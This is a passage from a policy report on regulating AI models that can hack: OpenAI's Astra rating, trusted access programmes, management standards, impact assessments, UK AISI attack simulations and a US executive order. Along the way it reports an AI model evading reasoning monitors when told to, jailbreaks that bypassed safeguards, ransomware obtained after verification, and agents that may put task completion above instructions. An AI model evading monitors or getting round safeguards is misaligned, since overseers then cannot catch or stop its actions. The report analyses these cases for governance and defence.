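OpenAI's definition of Critical also refers to "hardened" targets, so the classification depends heavily on what counts as hardened. Astra might have fallen short of Critical by Irregular's standard, but OpenAI counted the browser and operating system as hardened and concluded that Astra was Critical. This reading was more cautious and required the company to spend time and money. A developer that wanted to avoid the extra safeguards could have chosen the narrower reading, and neither SB 53 nor the Code defines "hardened".

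OpenAI could still release Astra with this rating, but the Preparedness Framework required it to reduce the risk of severe harm sufficiently, both during development and before release. The company encrypted saved copies of Astra, isolated its test environments and began monitoring everything the model did with tools. It paused some training for two weeks, partly because of the break-in at Hugging Face, and held back its largest training run until August 28. It also trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak prompts about hacking, compared with 59% for Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra refuses more requests from accounts that look risky.

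OpenAI's monitors read the model's written reasoning and can stop an agent that seems about to do something unauthorised. This safeguard is less reliable if the model can control what it writes there, and OpenAI found Astra better at this than Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes did. OpenAI has mostly seen such evasion when it asked for it, and Astra broke security rules less often than Sol in other tests, but the monitors matter most if the model does try to hide something.

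OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after its first warning. An internal committee reviewed the safeguards, the company's leaders decided they were sufficient, and the public received a summary. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 revision, had already argued that the text was not much of a commitment because it did not say how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The Astra decision supports this criticism. OpenAI did a great deal of work before the release, but the framework gives outsiders no standard for judging whether it was enough. The Attorney General would have the same trouble with the similar wording of the legal document.

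OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, announced that the company would revise its Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the change to Astra and the break-in. The change is reasonable because the break-in happened during internal testing, but a company that rewrites its rules just as a model reaches the top level could also relax them. SB 53 would require OpenAI to publish a justification for a material change to the legal framework, though probably not for a change to the voluntary framework alone.

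### The Frontier Model Forum's advice

The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' thresholds had converged on whether a model gives significant help to people with little expertise and whether it can carry out a whole attack alone. The Forum's report recommends that developers decide which models need close study by first using training compute to pick out candidates, then comparing each with a reference model to see whether its relevant abilities have materially changed.

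The Forum advises against basing this decision on any single test. In capture-the-flag exercises, the model is told exactly what to look for, and the solutions may be in its training data. Simulated networks usually have no defenders. The Forum suggests checking whether a model is much better than existing tools at difficult parts of an attack, such as finding an unknown flaw, writing complex malicious software or gaining wider access inside a system. It also admits that nobody yet knows what combination of results should determine the decision.

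The companies also do not agree on what "significant" help means. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that tests AI models, shows that a more exact threshold is possible. Its sample tier begins when a model succeeds half the time on hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours, a condition that an official could check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* singles out xAI and Magic for their emphasis on benchmark scores. But Astra, which built a working attack on a browser, would very probably reach METR's sample tier, so the tier could not distinguish it from a much weaker model that also reached it.

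Comparing each model only with existing tools can also hide a gradual rise in risk. Suppose five companies in turn release models, each slightly better at hacking than the last. Each company can truthfully report that its model added little, yet a beginner using the fifth model may be able to do far more than a beginner without one. Anthropic's policy partly deals with this. If Anthropic considers the industry's overall risk high and justifies going ahead partly by what its rivals are doing, it must explain the comparison in a published risk report. If that argument plays a major role, the board and an oversight trust must also approve the report. But the policy has no cyber threshold, so it's unclear when this procedure would apply to hacking.

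The Forum also tells companies to weigh the benefits to defenders, but doesn't say how. It mentions controlled trials, which compare people working with and without a model. A company could run one trial with attackers' tasks and another with defenders' tasks, but the results would still not show how many attackers and defenders would use the model. Mosk's comparison of firms inside and outside Project Glasswing is closer to what is needed because it covered real flaws and attacks, but it could only be done after the model was in use. The Forum accepts that the final choice between risks and benefits needs input from security experts and policymakers, whereas under the state laws the developer can make that choice without them.

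### Giving the stronger version to some users

Companies can give trusted users more access than the public gets. In staged access, a small group gets the model before others do. In trusted access, some users keep a stronger or less restricted version. Anthropic's Project Glasswing began as staged access, and the company's later pair of models, Mythos 5 and the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5, fits trusted access.

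OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two levels of the company's Daybreak programme. Daybreak Blue is for most defenders and gives them general-purpose models without the filters that screen ordinary users' requests, for work such as reviewing code, studying malware and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, for people whose authorised work includes writing exploits or testing live systems.

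OpenAI measured the difference with a set of advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits. Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Blue access helps with everyday defence, but it adds almost no help with attack techniques because the model still refuses. In one of OpenAI's examples, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with a request for a tool to get past the protection on passwords stored on a Mac. A thief might send the same request, so the safeguard at this level consists almost entirely of checking who the user is.

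For that check, OpenAI verifies identities, requires legal statements about authorised use and monitors accounts. Since September 1, individual members have also had to log in with a hardware security key, a small device that makes a stolen password much less useful. OpenAI released Astra more cautiously. At launch, ordinary users could have it review code for security but not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers got its advanced abilities first, and Daybreak Blue was to get them later.

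According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories (prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign) and responds differently to each. Security professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program for permission to do some of the riskier work.

### Whether defenders get enough out of it

The argument for staged access is that it lets defenders fix flaws before attackers find them. GPT-5.6-Cyber found a serious flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, which Google fixed after OpenAI reported it. According to TestingCatalog, by June 2026 OpenAI's scanning tool, Codex Security, had automatically detected fixes for more than 500,000 of its findings, and human reviewers had marked over 70,000 that were more or less serious as fixed.

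In one operating system, the same cyber model found over 400 flaws that could give an intruder greater control. In August, OpenAI was still working with others to report and repair the flaws the model had found. Someone has to write each patch, and every user has to install it. A head start of a few weeks may be enough for a browser that updates itself but not for a hospital that updates its machines once a year.

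Critics object that private companies decide who counts as a defender. Neither the Code nor the state laws give a rejected applicant a right of appeal. Governments may not choose better, and in June 2026 the US Commerce Department selected which organisations could have Mythos 5. A public authority would at least have to answer to courts and voters.

The checks can also fail. The Frontier Model Forum warns that applicants can fake credentials, people change jobs, and honest organisations sometimes employ dishonest people. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, security practitioner Helton calls Anthropic's verification not very robust and reports that, once verified, he could get Claude Opus 4.7 to write ransomware. He also wonders whether the programme exists to prevent harm or to protect Anthropic from lawsuits. Anthropic could have both motives,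 and fear of lawsuits would give it a reason to check its customers properly.

Unequal access is harder to fix. Large firms have staff to handle applications, while a small charity or a volunteer who maintains widely used software may not. It helps that OpenAI accepts individuals as well as organisations, but every extra check that keeps out criminals also slows down honest applicants. The Forum recognises that strict vetting may exclude smaller organisations from a useful model.

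All of these restrictions also lose value as rival and open models improve. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for this, using the example of Log4Shell, a well-known flaw in widely used software. IT Brief New Zealand reported that getting a model to find the flaw before it became public would have greatly helped attackers, but finding it now gives them nothing that ordinary scanners can't. Similarly, restricting access to a company's best hacking model gives defenders time while the company is ahead, but mostly slows down people who obey the restriction once anyone can download an equally good model.

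## Management standards and impact assessments, 2023 to 2026

A security firm that gets a model with fewer restrictions still has to decide what to build with it, who may use the result and when to switch it off. Developers' capability thresholds don't cover those decisions, but management standards and impact assessments can. A management standard sets out how an organisation should govern its AI work, and an impact assessment documents whom an AI system may affect and how. Either can make a firm consider the harm a hacking agent could do to strangers. But the main standards set no limit on hacking ability, and the EU's new impact assessment for deployers doesn't cover most hacking agents.

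### What a certificate certifies

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published the main AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. To get a certificate, a company hires an auditor to check that it has an AI policy, gives named people responsibility, assesses risks and impacts, chooses safeguards, audits itself and corrects its mistakes. The company chooses which of its activities the certificate covers.

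An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence about a company's procedures, not about what its agent will do on a network. A product standard for fire doors might require a door to withstand a fire for thirty minutes, while a management standard checks whether the manufacturer has a sound procedure for testing its doors and follows it. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a 42001 certificate, but in the summer of 2026 its models still reached real systems during security evaluations. The company may still have fully deserved the certificate, because the standard requires companies to learn from failures but doesn't require them to prevent every one.

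The documents most relevant to hacking differ in status and subject. Some concern attacks on AI systems, others attacks that use AI, and several can cover both.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Attacks on AI or with AI |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, management systems | Standard since December 2023, with certificates available | Either, if the company identifies the risk |
| ISO/IEC 42005, impact assessment | Guidance since May 2025 | Mainly with AI, as foreseeable misuse |
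| ISO/IEC 42006, certification bodies | Standard since July 2025 | Neither directly |
| ISO/IEC 23894, risk management | Guidance since February 2023 | Either, if the company identifies the risk |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary, version 1.0 since January 2023 | Either |
| NIST generative-AI profile | Voluntary, since July 2024 | Both, under one heading |
| NIST AI 800-1, misuse risk | Second public draft, January 2025 | With AI |
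| NIST Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Both, from the defender's side |
| ETSI EN 304 223, baseline security | European standard since January 2026 | Almost entirely on AI |

### The ISO documents

ISO/IEC 42005 comes closest to dealing with hacking. It guides a company through assessing a single system, including its intended uses, its foreseeable misuse and the people it may affect. A company that follows it honestly will almost certainly notice that a penetration-testing agent could attack someone who has not agreed to a test. The company could more easily miss the risk in a customer-service chatbot, because nobody there thinks of it as a hacking tool, even if its underlying model writes exploits just as well. The guidance doesn't include a test that would reveal this ability.

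ISO/IEC 23894 adapts ISO's general risk guidance to AI. That guidance defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, so a firm that reads it narrowly may put lawsuits and lost customers ahead of damage to third parties' servers. The firm will give harm to third parties proper weight only if avoiding that harm is one of its objectives.

Both documents are guidance, but a company that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must carry out a risk assessment and an impact assessment of some kind. The standard also lists safeguards, including controls on intended use, suppliers and event logs. A company can leave out a safeguard if it justifies the omission. The company also decides how much hacking ability is acceptable.

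ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for certification bodies, including how competent their auditors must be and how long an audit should take. It doesn't require auditors to test whether an AI system can hack. If a company's assessment wrongly concludes that its agent can't write exploits, the auditor may miss the error because the document is complete and properly signed.

*Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviews more than forty laws, standards and guides, including ISO/IEC 42005, and finds that risk-assessment frameworks set out a detailed structure but give too little guidance on how to do the assessments. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 and the NIST framework because they typically don't prescribe a common set of measurements.

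prEN 18228 is a draft European standard for AI risk management. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the drafters finished a text in December 2025 and sent it to the European Commission before the public enquiry. The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights across a broad range of products. That scope would be wide enough to include a hacking agent that could shut down a hospital ward, though a firm whose agent is not on the AI Act's high-risk list would be following the standard voluntarily.

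### NIST's general framework

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework divides AI risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For a hacking agent, this means putting somebody in charge, working out who could use or misuse it, testing it, and acting on the results. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), last updated in September 2026, still lists the framework, along with a concept note for a critical infrastructure version.

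The framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. Its generative-AI profile is more specific, and its "information security" heading covers both AI making hacking easier and attacks on AI systems. A company could appear to have dealt with hacking by protecting its own model, without checking whether that model can attack anyone else.

### AI 800-1 and the arithmetic of misuse

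*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) is a draft from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was then part of NIST. It sets seven objectives for developers, from identifying possible misuse to disclosing how they manage it. Its appendix on cyber misuse explains how to estimate the harm a model could add.

The draft covers deliberate misuse, such as a criminal having a model write an exploit, and expressly excludes accidents, such as an agent attacking a power company on its own. California's SB 53 has almost the opposite scope, so a developer that follows only one of them could overlook risks that the other covers.

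The appendix starts from the damage that a type of attack already causes and estimates how a model would change it. Suppose a model automates a step that takes 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If these attacks currently cost victims €400 million a year and nothing else changes, the model adds 25%, or €100 million a year.

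A model can also raise the share of attacks that succeed, which the appendix calls attainment, and the number of people able to attack, which it calls accessibility. Suppose the same model raised the success rate by 20% and the number of attackers by 40%. Although no single effect is larger than 40%, the three together would multiply annual damage by 1.25 × 1.2 × 1.4 = 2.1, bringing it to €840 million.

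The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that real effects are unlikely to be this simple. The estimate could be too high if the extra targets are harder to break into than the old ones, or too low if it considers only automation and cheaper attacks also attract new attackers.

For rare disasters, the appendix suggests multiplying the damage by the increase in likelihood. If a model raises the yearly chance of a €10 billion attack from 1% to 1.5%, it adds €50 million a year in expected damage. That is less than the €100 million from the faster ordinary attacks, but an electricity company might reasonably worry more about the disaster because the company could not survive it. The arithmetic helps a developer state its assumptions so that others can challenge them, but it doesn't determine how much added harm is acceptable.

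The appendix also ties testing to how an attacker would use the model. A criminal with a copy of the target software can try an exploit hundreds of times in private, so a model that succeeds once in fifty attempts may be good enough. Against a closely watched server, forty-nine failures would probably give the attacker away, so a single score can't describe both cases.

The draft also covers firms that build on someone else's model. It treats them as inheriting the model's misuse risk and advises them to start from the developer's information, focusing particularly on safeguards before release and monitoring afterwards. This approach suits a penetration-testing firm well if the developer shares enough information.

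NIST revised the draft after comments from more than seventy experts, but it relied partly on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in the same month. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), a note by the audit company BABL AI, still described it as an active draft in a March 2026 update. On November 24, 2026, NIST opened another draft for comment until February 22, 2027. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) concerns uplift, the extra help that people get from a model, which is one of the quantities needed for the calculations in AI 800-1.

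### Standards for securing AI

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft that NIST released on December 16, 2025. It is written for organisations that want to protect themselves, and one of its areas covers thwarting attacks that use AI. A bank, for example, can use it to prepare for faster phishing or automated break-ins. It is much less useful to a company that wants to know whether its own agent could carry out such a break-in.

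NIST planned to follow the preliminary text with an initial public draft, according to the law-firm note *Jana Farmer and Yusef Abutouq Cybersecurity Insight*. NIST has since published *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, which covers a January 2026 meeting on the preliminary text.

ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body, has adopted a baseline security standard for AI that grew out of the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The code is voluntary, and most of its thirteen principles protect AI systems against attacks such as training-data poisoning, theft of model weights and hidden instructions.

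Some of the British code's provisions would still limit a hacking agent. An AI system should have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and the organisation must assess the risk of granting them. If the organisation relies on human oversight to control a risk, it must build technical measures that make the oversight work. Users should know which uses the organisation prohibits. The code also calls for inventories and audit trails.

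Another provision deals with functions a system doesn't need. The code's example is a model that can handle several kinds of data in a product that uses only one. The same reasoning could apply to a booking assistant built on a model that can write exploits, since booking doesn't require that skill. But the provision concerns security risks to the system, so a developer could argue that it creates no duty to consider risks to other people.

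NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May 2026 meeting of more than 400 people about attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST now plans to update its incident guidelines and clarify the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. How these are divided matters for a penetration-testing agent because its model, scaffolding and target often belong to three different organisations.

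### Who must assess fundamental rights

*Article 27* of the EU AI Act will require some deployers to assess how a system could affect people's fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment, before they use it. The duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services for most systems on the Act's high-risk list, and to any deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It does not cover the critical infrastructure systems on that list.

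A public hospital that uses an AI agent to test its network does not need a fundamental rights assessment for the agent, even though the hospital is a public body, because penetration testing is not on the high-risk list. It would need one for a system that decides which emergency patients doctors see first. A public electricity company would not need one even for the AI that keeps its grid stable, because that use falls under the list's infrastructure entry, which is exempt.

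An AI agent that police use to break into phones and profile suspects may need an assessment under Article 27 because of the profiling. Profiling suspects during an investigation can be a listed use, but breaking into a phone is not. A private security firm with commercial customers will almost always fall outside Article 27.

The lawmakers were thinking mainly of systems that make or inform decisions about people, such as whether to give someone a loan. A hacking agent usually affects people indirectly, by exposing their records or shutting down a service they need. These effects can be just as serious, but a list of decision-making uses is a poor way to find them.

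*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises the duty for its limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The paper gives August 2026 as the starting date, which the EU has since moved to December 2, 2027.

On November 16, 2026, the European Commission published a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment and an explanatory notice. Both are open for comment until January 15, 2027, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The AI Office wrote the template with input from the EU's fundamental rights agency. Once it is final, deployers will have to use it and send the results to the authority that supervises AI products in their country. They must update the assessment if the facts change, but they don't need the authority's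 approval before deploying the system.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for EU-funded researchers that is not official guidance, offers a method deployers can use now. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the method rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averaging. The same rule is sensible for hacking agents, because a low risk to the privacy of a hospital's staff should not offset a high risk that a test shuts down intensive care.

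### What a data protection assessment adds

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already requires a different assessment. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, must carry out a data protection impact assessment if that use is likely to create a high risk to people. This duty applies to private firms and public bodies, whether or not they use AI.

The requirement for a data protection assessment covers many penetration tests that Article 27 leaves out. The hospital's agent may reach thousands of patient records, so the hospital probably needs an assessment, and the security firm would normally have to help with it. If the assessment shows a high risk that the hospital cannot reduce, the hospital must consult the data protection authority before going ahead, and Article 27 has no similar step.

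The DPD en xarxa's 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* combines the two assessments. Its data protection part covers the purpose and legal basis for processing data, how much data the organisation uses, how long it keeps them, and people's rights to see, correct and erase them. These questions are useful for patient records, but the answers would not show that an agent could stop a water pump. A cyberattack on a factory could cause enormous damage but hardly appear in the assessment if it exposed no personal data.

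An organisation that must carry out both a fundamental rights assessment and a data protection assessment can avoid some duplication. Under the 2024 wording, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, the first complemented the second. The later wording of *Article 27* lets a deployer refer to the relevant parts of its data protection assessment or copy them in. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) has also consulted on its own *DPIA Template*.

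### An assessment for a penetration-testing agent

Suppose a security firm in Porto is one of the forty with access to the fuller version of Heron, the imaginary model from Lyon. It builds a penetration-testing agent called Ferret, and its first customer is the public hospital. The AI Act doesn't require the firm to write an impact assessment, but the hospital insists on one, and the firm would also need one for a 42001 certificate. In outline, the firm writes:

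- Intended use: Ferret looks for weaknesses in computer systems whose owners have agreed in writing to a test. At least one human tester is on duty while it runs. It does not test medical devices connected to patients.
- Foreseeable misuse: A customer may list a competitor's servers as its own. An employee may run Ferret privately, or a thief may steal an employee's login. Someone may hide instructions in a file that Ferret reads. Without any misuse, Ferret may also find a password that opens a supplier's system and try it.
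- Affected third parties: These include patients, hospital staff, an outside laboratory connected to the hospital's network, and the company that hosts the hospital's website along with its other customers.
- Limits on targets: The hospital supplies a list of systems, and the firm checks that the hospital controls each one. A separate network gateway, which Ferret cannot change, blocks every other address. Permission expires at the end of the test.
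- Human approval: Ferret may scan and read configuration files alone. A tester must approve each use of an exploit or a discovered password on a live system, and any change to data. If nobody answers, Ferret waits.
- Stopping rule: The gateway disconnects Ferret if it tries to reach an unlisted system, if a hospital service slows down sharply, or if monitoring fails. The hospital can also stop the test by telephone at any time. The firm then saves the evidence, warns anyone affected, and restarts only after a second person has found the cause and checked the gateway.

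The laboratory is the hardest problem. Leaving it out would make the test less realistic, because a real attacker could enter the hospital through it, but the hospital cannot authorize testing of a system it does not own. The firm asks the laboratory for separate written consent and, when the laboratory agrees only to a weekend test, changes the schedule. Without the entry on third parties, the firm might have discovered that it needed this consent only after Ferret had entered the laboratory's network.

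The firm puts the target limits in the gateway as well as in Ferret's instructions, because an agent may misread an instruction or put finishing the task ahead of following it. The gateway can also fail if somebody misconfigures it, so a tester tries to reach a forbidden address before every job. The October 2026 guide by NIST, NSA and CISA similarly makes it a key practice to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work after an incident.

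Human approval is harder to get right. One of GAO's policy options is to require human authorisation for consequential AI actions, but approval does little good if the human doesn't read the request. If Ferret asks for permission 300 times a night, a tired tester will start agreeing to everything. The firm therefore lets Ferret take harmless actions without approval and has it explain each remaining request in two sentences, naming the system and the worst likely result.

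Raza and colleagues' framework offers a way to test this control. It caps an agent's oversight rating at "below expectations" if the agent scores under 0.80 for seeking confirmation. If that score is the share of risky actions for which the agent asks first, an agent could take 40 risky actions, 8 of them without asking, and still avoid the cap. That might be tolerable for an office assistant but not for Ferret. The firm should use technical controls to block unapproved actions and treat even one as a failed test.

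Anyone who notices Ferret should also be able to find out whose it is. The Senate Commerce Committee (2026) wrote in November that some US banks could not tell whether an agent in a customer's account was acting for the customer or was rogue. The firm gives the hospital and its hosting company the addresses Ferret will use and a phone number that someone answers at night.

### Whether assessments change decisions

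There is little direct evidence on whether assessments of hacking agents change what organisations do. Showing that one did would require knowing what the organisation would have done without it, and companies seldom publish abandoned plans. The best recent case is OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6 Astra, after which the company delayed some of its training.

That case supports capability assessments more than management standards, because OpenAI had decided in advance what a Critical result would require. The break-in at Hugging Face also influenced the delay, so it is hard to say how much the assessment achieved on its own. A company has much less reason to change anything if it writes its assessment after it has sold the product and no result would make it stop.

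Outsiders also need a way to check the answers. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several research and advocacy groups complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and call for the EU to build the capacity to verify them. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they changed their risk assessments after the incidents of 2026. Their answers could be better evidence than another completed template, if the Commission publishes them.

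The AI Office is also recruiting deployers to try the draft Article 27 template on their own systems. It could ask them whether they understood the questions and what they changed after using the template. Even good answers would provide little information about agents that hack, because only deployers covered by Article 27 can volunteer.

A standard for the agents themselves would make Ferret's assessment easier to check. Another GAO policy option is to restrict autonomous AI in consequential security work until it is certified. The Senate Commerce Committee letter calls for NIST to develop evaluation methods and standards for defensive AI tools. Until those exist, the hospital has to rely on the firm's own tests of Ferret or pay another expert to repeat them.

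## The US federal response to models that can hack, April to December 2026

A government can ask a developer for an unreleased model and test its hacking skills on a practice network, whereas a hospital has to trust its supplier's tests or pay someone to repeat them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested models' hacking skills since 2023, and its results are the best public evidence of how fast those skills grew in 2026. The US federal government responded to this growth with a voluntary testing scheme, but the scheme's threshold is classified and officials have declined to release the main documents.

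### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI's main test in April was The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers in four sections. The model starts inside the network without any passwords. It has to find weaknesses, steal logins, move from machine to machine and then copy data out of a protected database. This takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model had completed all the steps before April. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the steps are grouped into nine milestones that count towards a score, so evaluators can compare models that don't finish.

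AISI also uses Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, and Zero Energy, a better-protected company network.

| Model | Test | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 (2 of 10 in the first report) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
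| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 finished runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time. Mythos Preview achieved a complete takeover in three of ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of at least one complete takeover, if the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures. A full-length attempt with Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85.

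A real company might well notice such an attack, but The Last Ones has no defenders or defensive software, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that it could already reach. The testers also told the model to attack, so the result is not evidence that it would do so unprompted. However, Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so an attacker who used more tokens might get further.

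Anthropic had estimated that rivals would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). GPT-5.5 came close within a month, and the public could already use it. AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a method that bypassed its safeguards on every malicious cyber request they tried, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not confirm that the final version worked.

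The two models may have been less evenly matched than this suggests. Epoch AI, a research organisation, puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT-5.5 only two or three. Epoch says an early version of Mythos Preview was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. AISI saw a similar jump when it tested a newer version, as the table shows. This complicates any rule that has officials test a model only once, because customers may later get a different version under the same name.

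AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also estimates the pace of progress, using the length of hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. A task's length is the time an expert would need to complete it. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both then beat that trend. The exact figures are uncertain because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, but a fixed threshold would go out of date quickly at either rate.

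Zero Energy addresses one objection to the April results, that The Last Ones contains deliberate weaknesses. Zero Energy's builders planted no route into its network, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1. AISI spent five months on it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically broke in after 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

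Those runs also had easier conditions than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. An attacker using the public version would have to get past the safeguards first, and an alert company might catch the intrusion. AISI still thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also finds a meaningful risk to real systems, despite Astra's failures against fully hardened targets.

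### The shelved draft of May

The White House reacted quickly to Mythos Preview, though it is hard to tell how much AISI's April result influenced it. By the end of April it had urged Anthropic not to give more organisations access to the model, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Axios cited.

Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) notes that the leading developers were already letting the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models. A seven-page draft order, which officials showed to companies on May 19, would have set up a more formal scheme in which developers volunteered certain frontier models for review 90 days before release. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the Treasury would have run the reviews with help from security agencies, and participating companies would have given operators of critical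 infrastructure early access.

President Trump called off the signing on May 21, about three hours before the ceremony. He said he disliked parts of the draft and thought it "could have been a blocker" (Seddiq, 2026, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*). He also did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Another worry was that a company that had given the US government a model for 90 days might be unable to share it with an allied government that wanted to run its own tests.

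Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) observed that the draft disclaimed any mandatory authority and "still couldn't survive a few last-minute calls". The criticism is fair, but the President's worry also had some basis, because GPT-5.5 had nearly caught up with Mythos Preview in under a month. A company that waited 90 days could lose its lead to a competitor that had not volunteered.

Trump signed a revised order on June 2 without a ceremony. David Sacks, the former White House AI chief, had secured a 30-day window and kept the scheme voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory, according to an unnamed source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the White House stressed it was not overseeing all new models, which it said would be government overreach.

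### What Section 3 of the order provides

The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to create a test and a framework for using it. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work. The Commerce Department, whose centre had been doing the voluntary testing, has only a consulting role.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The text is slightly ambiguous about whether the director also decides if each model has reached that threshold. It makes more practical sense if the director does, since somebody has to interpret the results.

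Suppose a company in Denver has a model as good at hacking as Heron, the imaginary model from Lyon. The company may ask the government whether the order covers the model. If it does, the company may give officials access for up to 30 days, under agreed terms on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The company and the government then choose together which "trusted partners" will get the model early. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic had chosen its partners alone. The order doesn't say who decides if the two sides disagree, but the scheme is voluntary, so the company can presumably withdraw.

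The 30-day window comes before release to the trusted partners rather than to the public, so the cut from 90 days is smaller than it looks. If the Denver company plans to give its model to security firms on October 1 and to the public on December 1, the 30-day window opens on September 1, while a 90-day window before public release would open on September 2. If the company skips the partner stage and releases the model to everyone, the order doesn't specify when the window should open.

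The phrase "up to" also makes 30 days a maximum, so a company that offers three days has followed the order. Three days may be enough to run an existing test. AISI, for example, tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy between November 10 and 13. But it would not be enough to build a new test for a model that is too capable for the existing ones.

The order doesn't require particular safeguards for a covered model, and the government can't use Section 3 to delay its release. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, a signatory may not release a model until it has judged the risk acceptable. The American scheme gives defenders time to prepare for a dangerous model but leaves the model's safety to the developer and other applicable laws.

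The last clause states that nothing in Section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from using the section to create a licensing scheme, but does not limit their powers under other laws. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic its export licence letter ten days after the signing.

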